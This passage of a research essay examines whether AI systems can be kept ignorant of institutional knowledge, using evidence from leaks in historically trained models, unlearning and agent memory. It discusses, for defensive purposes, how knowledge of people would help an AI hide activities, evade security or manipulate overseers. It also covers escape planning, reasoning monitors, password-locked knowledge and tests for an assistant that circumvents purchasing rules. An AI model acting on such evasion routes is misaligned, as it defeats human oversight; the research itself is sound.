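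The older models' own results are more relevant to how models use documents in the prompt. These models were trained before the news they were asked about, but they could read the headlines, and their answers still predicted returns well. Trading on their answers gave a Sharpe ratio (average profit relative to its variability) of 3.20, compared with 3.65 for the 2024 model. A training cutoff therefore did little to stop a model from using new economic information, at least when it already understood what a profit warning or a lawsuit means for a company.

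Yan and colleagues did not test relearning, but their models would be well suited to such a test. Researchers could make the 2024 model unlearn the events of 2014, fine-tune both it and the 2013 model on part of the news from 2014, and compare how quickly each learns the rest. The 2013 model would serve as a reference model, which is hard to obtain for real economic knowledge.

### Leaks in models trained on old books

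A cutoff in 2013 removes recent events but hardly any institutions. Much earlier cutoffs remove more. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. That text should contain nothing about the New Deal, the package of American economic laws that began in 1933.

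A classifier removed documents with signs of a later date, but some got through. An earlier version with 7 billion weights clearly contained knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version contained some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. It may contain knowledge of the New Deal too, because the announcement also attributes a sample answer on Roosevelt to this version.

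That answer names real laws but gets many details wrong. It gives 1937 instead of 1945 as the end of Roosevelt's presidency and dates the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, although Congress passed both in 1933. A leak can evidently give a model a rough outline of an institution but few reliable facts about it.

Levine and colleagues describe several ways later knowledge can get into the language model talkie. A library may record the wrong date for a modern book, or an old book may have a modern introduction. The newest software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. The researchers also used current Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, which inevitably shaped its behaviour. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in the style of online list articles.

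In *A Language Model from 1913* (June 2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues described TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They tried harder to prevent leaks by removing library stamps and other modern additions and by restricting the fine-tuning answers to words from old documents. They asked both models about historical events before and after their cutoffs. An answer counted as correct in the table if it added accurate information to the description in the question, even without the right year.

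| Model | Correct on events before its cutoff | Correct on events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 53.3% | 0.9% of 1,025 |
| TypewriterLM, fine-tuned on 287,860 examples | 20.3% | 0.6% of 1,168 |
| TypewriterLM, fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples | 20.5% | 0.3% of 1,168 |

TypewriterLM appears to leak less, but it also retains much less about the events its training data should cover. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives 1.7% for talkie and 3.0% and 1.5% for the two versions of TypewriterLM. The leaks amount to only about nine events for talkie and about seven and three or four for the TypewriterLM versions, so the test can't show which model has the cleaner training data. A low score may also hide leaks, because a model that retains little of the history in its training data will also retain little of any leaked history.

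Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to misdated periodicals. Library records often date a periodical by its first issue, so later volumes passed the filter. An early version of TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the training data included a late volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The model could also state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The likely source was *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which started in 1882.

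A developer building a materials model would want to keep that second publication. A report on minerals has to say which country the mines are in, and this one also gave the country's founding date. A filter for political documents could easily miss it.

### Learning to program without having read about computers

A model trained on old text has no hidden knowledge of Python to recover, so it provides a cleaner test of how models acquire an unfamiliar skill. Levine and colleagues tested models of several sizes on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and included other Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem.

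The models solved only problems that needed a single simple line, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved only slowly with model size, and models trained on web text, which includes code, did far better at every size.

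This contrasts with the open-book result, in which filtered models answered questions from an abstract almost as well as an unfiltered one. A few examples taught little of a skill, whereas a passage can easily supply a fact. Talkie's poor training data may have made the gap look larger. In experiments on scanned books, Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions as from human ones, rising to 70% after some cleaning.

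According to the model card for *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 transcripts of software repairs. In each of five runs, the fine-tuned model solved between 16 and 23 of 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an average of 4.48%. This score is low, but the tasks require fixing real faults in existing Python projects, which is much harder than writing one line of code.

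Ricdomolm also fine-tuned a model pretrained on web text in the same way, and it solved 5.75%. If the difference is real, never having read about computers lowered talkie's final score by only about a fifth. But the margins of error overlap, and both scores are so low that the models may have managed only the easiest repairs. A stronger pair of models might show a much larger difference.

The model card doesn't give the total amount of training text, but the training took about 2,000 steps on eight chips, with sequences of up to 65,536 tokens. If each chip processed one full sequence per step, the total was about a billion tokens, or 0.4% of talkie's pretraining. That much training would cost around 300 dollars by the rule of thumb used for the cost of undoing a filter. The transcripts are harder to replace than the computing because they record successful work by systems that could already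 program.

### Python as a substitute for institutions

Python is a useful substitute because the model has almost no knowledge of it and a computer can check whether a program works. No experiment on economic knowledge comes close to meeting both conditions. Even talkie's training data includes plenty of case law and newspapers, which give it a background in courts, banks and stock exchanges that a filtered materials model would lack.

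Institutions should in some ways be easier to learn than Python because their rules are written in ordinary language. A model that can read a sentence about a purchasing limit already has most of what it needs to apply the limit. Python has an unfamiliar notation, and one wrong character can break a program. Talkie's poor results with Python examples in the prompt may therefore overstate how hard it would be for a restricted model to follow a contract or a regulation.

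Other parts of institutional knowledge should be harder to relearn. A Python program does the same thing each time, so a programmer can run it, read the error message and try again. In dealings with institutions, an official may interpret a rule unexpectedly, a competitor may respond to a plan, and a failed attempt may alert people to what the system is doing. Experienced people never write down much of what they know about such situations. There is no close equivalent to software-repair transcripts for this knowledge, although court records, business case studies and accounts of negotiations contain some of it.

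In a closer test, researchers would filter law and economics out of a model's training data, give the model a set of regulations, and ask it to plan a purchase that people in a simulated organisation would have to approve. They could then compare it with an unfiltered model, first with the regulations alone and then after fine-tuning on records of earlier purchases.

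## What this means for keeping institutional knowledge out of deployed systems

The proposal to build capable AI that knows little about people is older than most experiments on unlearning. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) asked safety researchers to put more effort into systems that do without human models, meaning anything a system has learned about what people want or approve of, or about how they think and behave. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work.

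### The case for AI without human models

The main argument is that people can check a system's work more reliably when the system can't predict what they will approve. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system, and people inspect the design before it is built. If the AI understands transit but not people, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good. If the AI can also predict what the inspectors will approve, it may have found a design that only looks good, which is easier than finding a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, so that a high score becomes weaker evidence of what the student knows.

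They also expect mistakes in building the system to do less damage. A programming error that reversed the system's goal would do more harm if the goal was human welfare than if it was solving puzzles. A good psychological model of the people in charge would make it much easier for a system to hide its activities or find ways around security. More speculatively, a detailed model of a person might be conscious, or might contain something that acts on goals of its own.

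Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is unclear how to use such a system. A transit system is for people, for example, so it is hard even to state the task without describing them. Even abstract puzzles contain a little information about whoever wrote them.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted most of this reasoning but thought the approach would sacrifice too much performance. An AI could do a vast number of things, most of them useless or unwelcome, and each bit of information about what people want halves the possibilities. Twenty bits narrow about a million possibilities down to one. The most useful systems will be those with the most information about what people want, and a system with a lot of this information has a model of humans whether or not its developer wanted one. Developers who avoid giving their systems this information will fall behind competitors who don't.

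Shah's other objection, from a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, is that judging a system's reasoning during training, as well as its results, teaches the system about its judges. But this oversight may also catch a system that gets right answers in a dangerous way. Shah guessed, purely for illustration, that judging the reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about humans, and a sales system only 1% more.

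Garrabrant replied that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk and both deserve attention. By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. A monitor might be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but if the system is supposed to think about people, it is much harder to tell whether it is helping them or manipulating them. Shah agreed that developers should favour tasks in physics and engineering over sales and marketing, but expected this protection to fail in a far more capable system. If such a system had goals, it would seek resources, which would give it a reason to learn about humans, and it could learn quickly.

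### From human minds to institutions

These arguments are about minds and apply only partly to markets, laws and organisations. Garrabrant's point about monitoring applies best. A materials model has little reason to think about who owns a company, so a monitor could flag it when it does. But if the model has to read contracts and safety rules, the monitor will raise false alarms every day.

The argument about inspections applies when the inspection follows a known rule. A system that knows a certifier tests three samples from each batch could make three good samples. But a laboratory that picks its own samples and pulls them apart will learn how strong they are, regardless of what the system knows about certification.

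Knowledge of institutions would make manipulation more effective, because persuading an employee achieves little unless that employee can sign an order or unlock an account. The worries about consciousness and hidden goals hardly apply to this knowledge, since it concerns things like statutes and prices rather than minds.

Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, extends the idea to parts of institutional knowledge. He suggests removing known persuasion strategies and most facts about a model's own situation, such as who runs the AI company and the company's position in international politics. A system that tried to escape human control would then have to plan without knowing what people outside the company were doing or what countermeasures they had prepared. Roger thinks a model could hardly work out the facts about its situation by reasoning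 alone. It could probably rediscover persuasion strategies, though, so removing those helps mainly if people also monitor its written reasoning.

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes a legal ban on training AI on neuroscience and behavioural economics, including research on loss aversion (people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain). Companies would have to document what they left out and disclose random samples of their training data, and governments could pay hackers who got a model to reveal forbidden material. Skladany admits that AI might still discover these human weaknesses from the way people talk to each other.

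Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives a more general argument. Luuk describes a system's effect on the world as

$$IKC + KC + C,$$

where $I$ is its intelligence, $K$ its relevant knowledge and $C$ its control, meaning the actions it is able and allowed to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. The middle term covers established procedures, which a system can follow without much intelligence. The formula is a sketch, but it shows why Luuk puts control first. With $I = K = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, the total is 1.5. Cutting knowledge to a fifth lowers it to 0.7, while cutting control to a fifth lowers it to 0.3.

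Luuk defines a system's knowledge to include anything it can read with its initial permissions. By this definition, a filtered model with an open search tool has almost no limit on its knowledge, so Luuk recommends limiting what a system can retrieve as well as what it trains on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists limits on a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence as ways to avoid hazardous capabilities. Restricting a system's domain mainly limits its generality.

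### Facts, concepts and skills

Roger, Skladany and Luuk each single out certain knowledge instead of trying to remove all of economics and law. That is sensible, because some institutional knowledge is much easier to keep out than the rest. Institutional knowledge includes particular facts, such as that a laboratory's director can approve orders of up to 20,000 dollars; general concepts, such as credit; and practised skills, such as getting a reluctant supplier to offer credit. The table gives a rough judgement based on the experiments so far, few of which tested institutional knowledge directly.

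| Kind of knowledge | Return through the prompt | Return through stored notes | Return through weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Immediate, if the text states them | Lasts until someone deletes the notes | Unlearned model: a few examples, even of other facts. Filtered model: only from text that contains or implies them |
| Concepts | Often possible from a definition | Gradual, as explanations build up | Unlearned model: a little related text. Filtered model: much more text on the subject |
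| Skills | Limited, from a few examples | Probably partial, as written procedures | Unlearned model: fast. Filtered model: many records of successful work |

The essay *critique of machine unlearning* argues that removal suits facts that are rare and connected to little else. Suppose a model knows that a supplier gets paid only on delivery and that the buyer can refuse a delivery. It can then deduce that the buyer can hold up the supplier's money. To keep the model from knowing this, a developer could remove the conclusion and one of the two facts behind it, which loses something useful, or disable logical inference, which ruins the model. The developer could also train the model not to combine the two facts, but according to the essay, such training would probably be shallow and easy to undo. The name of a company's head of security doesn't pose this problem, because nobody can deduce it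 from general knowledge.

Talkie's results with Python suggest that skills are harder to regain through the prompt. A filtered assistant would probably need to train on records of successful negotiations or purchases, the equivalent of talkie's software-repair transcripts. Its owner may well have such records, especially if the company keeps transcripts of the assistant helping with this work.

### Notes that an assistant keeps

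Many deployed systems are agents, which use tools and save notes between tasks. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning in a model's weights carries over to the whole agent. They used three methods to make two 8-billion-parameter models unlearn 5% of TOFU's fictional authors, then added a store of notes, a search tool, or both. They scored answers by their word overlap with the correct ones.

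For Qwen3-8B, the unlearning method that seemed to work best in tests of the weights alone did worst in the complete agent. It lowered the score on the forgotten authors from 43.6% to 16.8%, but adding notes raised it to 30.1%, and adding both notes and search raised it to 36.9%. The other model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower on the forgotten authors with both additions than with neither, but it also became much worse at questions about the authors it was supposed to keep.

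Qwen3-8B appeared to recover three-quarters of its lost score, but it can't have copied the answers, because the notes and web pages held no record of the forgotten authors. Notes about other authors may have helped it recall the answers, or only shown it how a typical answer is worded, which would raise a score based on shared words. Lin and colleagues didn't give the notes to the original models, so we can't tell how much they would have gained. The experiment does show that testing the weights alone can give the wrong ranking of unlearning methods for the complete agent.

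Information can also move between the weights and the notes. For example, an agent might write down something it remembers, lose it from its weights through unlearning, and later read it again. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) calls this movement parameter-memory backflow and addresses it by unlearning from both at once. Deleting the original note may not be enough, because the agent may have summarised it or linked it to other documents. The paper's method traces which stored items depend on the deleted one, though it may miss information that one agent has passed to another.

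### Why institutions are harder to fence off than virology

O'Brien and colleagues could begin filtering with a list of terms because virology has its own vocabulary, which most texts never use. A list for finance would probably include "bond" and "yield", which also appear together in many chemistry papers, with different meanings. A classifier could learn the difference, but even the chemistry papers contain some institutional knowledge. Many of them list the funding agency, the materials supplier and the authors' competing interests.

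O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. They contrast this with tendencies such as toxicity, where other researchers found that filtering sometimes made models easier to provoke into toxic output. Particular facts about institutions are usually precise knowledge of this kind. Bargaining and persuasion may be more like toxicity, since people show how to do them in ordinary conversation on any subject. The model that learned about the New Deal from stray documents was exposed to far less institutional material than a set of modern materials papers would contain.

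The parts of an institution are also useful separately. A contract, for example, combines agreement, payment and authority. A materials assistant needs to understand agreement to follow a test protocol shared by two laboratories, payment to compare the costs of two alloys, and authority to know who may start the furnace. A developer who leaves these concepts in the model leaves most of what a reader needs to understand a contract, just as the permitted facts about animals together define a tiger.

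Filtering's stability under fine-tuning on Wikipedia text is one of the best results for the method, but it may not carry over to institutional knowledge. Many Wikipedia articles are about companies, laws and governments, so a model filtered to lack this knowledge could learn a good deal of it from the same text.

### A materials assistant reads a contract

For example, a laboratory might buy nickel powder under a supply contract that allows at most 200 parts per million of oxygen and gives the laboratory 14 days to reject a faulty batch. The supplier owes 1% of the price for each week a delivery is late, up to 10%. A batch arrives on 3 March with 260 parts per million of oxygen, and a materials assistant has to recommend what to do.

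If the developer filtered its training data, the assistant can still do most of the job. It can compare 260 with 200, work out that the deadline is 17 March, and draft a rejection that cites the right clause. It may not know that in many legal systems a buyer who goes on using faulty goods can lose the right to reject them, so it might suggest a trial run with the powder. But it can also work out things that the contract doesn't state. The penalty for delay stops growing after ten weeks, so further delay costs the supplier nothing extra. A capable model could generalise from this that penalties influence what companies do, save that as a note, and use it on the next contract.

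An unlearned assistant might do worse at first, because unlearning can damage a model's ability to use information in its prompt. But its weights would probably still hold most of what it once knew about contracts, and reading this one could bring some of it back. If the laboratory also fine-tuned the assistant on a few dozen old contracts and letters, the assistant could recover knowledge that none of those documents contain, such as what happens to unpaid orders when a supplier goes bankrupt.

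An assistant trained to ignore commercial and legal text, for example by adding circuit breaking to a filtered model, would be least able to exploit the contract. It would probably also miss the oxygen limit, which is materials information that happens to be in a contract. Someone could copy the technical limits onto a separate sheet, a sensible precaution for the filtered assistant as well. But the assistant may not keep ignoring commercial and legal text once the laboratory starts updating it.

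### How much text ordinary work supplies

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had regained part of the missing biology knowledge after fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. If each task involves 50,000 tokens of documents and messages, an assistant would handle that many tokens in 6,100 tasks, or 305 days at 20 tasks a day. These tokens could restore missing knowledge only if someone later trains the model on them, and only to the extent that they cover the missing subject.

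If $D$ is the number of relevant tokens, $L$ the number of tokens per task and $f$ the share of them that is on topic, the number of tasks is

$$n = \frac{D}{Lf}.$$

The estimate of 6,100 tasks holds if $f$ is 1, as it was for the biology papers. If a contract takes up 1,000 of the 50,000 tokens in each task, $f$ is 0.02 and $n$ is 305,000. One laboratory would need about 42 years to complete that many tasks, but a developer who collected the records of 1,000 such laboratories would need about 15 days. O'Brien and colleagues also went through their papers twice, so half as many tasks would supply as much distinct text.

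These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because nobody has measured how much text restores institutional knowledge, or whether that text works as well when mixed with other material. They are far too reassuring for an unlearned model. Five examples were enough to restore most of the biology knowledge after RMU, and an assistant could collect five contracts in a morning.

### How much protection ignorance gives

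Removing institutional knowledge can be useful even if the system could later relearn it. A system without this knowledge has to be told things or work them out, and people can log what it reads, limit what it can search and monitor its written reasoning, whereas a system with the knowledge in its weights can use it with much less warning. A developer who filters the training data also doesn't have to start again after every update, provided the new text is unrelated to the missing subject. Even partial ignorance could slow a badly behaved system and make it more likely to be detected.

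The argument against keeping institutional knowledge out of deployed systems is that a model is given the facts in the course of useful work, and a capable model can derive much of the rest. Roger accepts this limit and doesn't expect the approach to work on a radically superintelligent system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise argued in a 2014 book that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence.

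Luuk replies to Bostrom that a conclusion about the physical world becomes knowledge only after someone tests it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. The need for testing protects institutional knowledge less, because a system can often test its ideas about an institution easily, for example by asking a supplier whether it gives discounts.

Luuk's simulation also suggests that slow tests matter more than missing knowledge. Simulated agents searched for improvements by testing one idea at a time. An agent that started with 10% of the relevant knowledge and always chose the best idea took 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, but only 9.4 when each test took one. With quick tests and 70% of the knowledge, a nearly perfect agent took 12 or 13 steps. Luuk concludes that restricting initial knowledge is effective, but these figures don't show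 that, though the comparison is imperfect because the simulated problems also differed in other ways. Required approvals had a clearer effect, cutting a highly intelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times in the case with quick tests.

Shah's point about performance also applies to safety, because missing knowledge can cause harm. An assistant that lacks information about a ban on a solvent may recommend the solvent, and one that has little information about people may fail to predict that they would object to a plan.

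Removal therefore looks most worthwhile for facts about the developer's staff, security and political position, which a materials assistant seldom needs and can't easily deduce. It looks least promising for general concepts such as payment and authority. Keeping records of negotiations and purchases out of later training may be the best protection against relearning skills. Requiring a person to approve every order limits what the assistant can do, regardless of what it has learned.

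### Tests for a deployed system

Most of the experiments assume that someone wants the missing knowledge. Anthropic, for example, describes its relearning test of GRAM as an attacker training the model on a small amount of malicious data. A deployed assistant is exposed to the knowledge by accident, mixed with other material in its training documents, and its owner pays for the documents and the training as part of ordinary business. Estimates of what recovery would cost an attacker are therefore of little use here. The experiments on fine-tuning with unrelated text are closer to this situation, but they used Wikipedia articles or arithmetic problems instead of a customer's records.

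Before relying on an assistant's ignorance, a developer would need to test the weights. The T and V test, which retrains a model on some of the removed facts (T) and checks whether others (V) return, would work for specific institutional facts. The developer should try several learning rates and question formats, and give a reference model the same training for comparison. Roger expects the test to work fairly well even on a model that hides what it knows, because training it to answer the questions in T should make it try to answer those in V too.

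The test can miss knowledge the model still has if the unlearning method makes the model resistant to fine-tuning in general. Roger warns that such a model could still reveal the knowledge to anyone who supplied a password. The developer could check for this resistance by seeing whether the same fine-tuning teaches the model some harmless new facts.

A second round of tests should imitate ordinary updates. The developer would fine-tune the assistant on as much customer material as it is likely to receive in its lifetime, and measure its institutional knowledge at several points. Repeating the test with all contracts and regulations removed from the material would show how much the assistant learns from the rest.

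The developer also needs to see what the assistant does with institutional information that nobody asked it to use. One way is to give it a difficult materials problem with a budget slightly too small, and include the purchasing rules among its documents. Researchers could then see whether it asks for more money, changes the design or looks for a way around the rules, and compare its behavior with an unfiltered model's. They should also run it through months of simulated work with its notes switched on, test it, delete the notes and everything derived from them, and test it again, because any ability that disappears with the notes wasn't in the weights.

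The final score should come from the worst case, since an average over many safe set-ups could hide one that fails. Lin and colleagues define the recoverability of forgotten knowledge in an agent $A$ as

$$\text{Rec}(A) = \sup_{c,\,a}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[S(A, x, c, a)\right],$$

where $x$ is a question about the knowledge, $c$ is a set-up (such as with or without notes), $a$ is a permitted way of prompting the agent or letting it use tools, and $S$ measures how much of the knowledge appears in anything the agent reads, does or writes. The supremum, $\sup$, is the highest average score that any combination of $c$ and $a$ can reach. An agent passes if this is below a chosen limit and its usefulness on other tasks has fallen by no more than a second limit.

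An assistant that can read contracts will almost certainly fail this test for the facts in them. The developer would have to set separate limits for facts, concepts and skills, and repeat the tests whenever the assistant gets new training data, a new tool or access to new documents.
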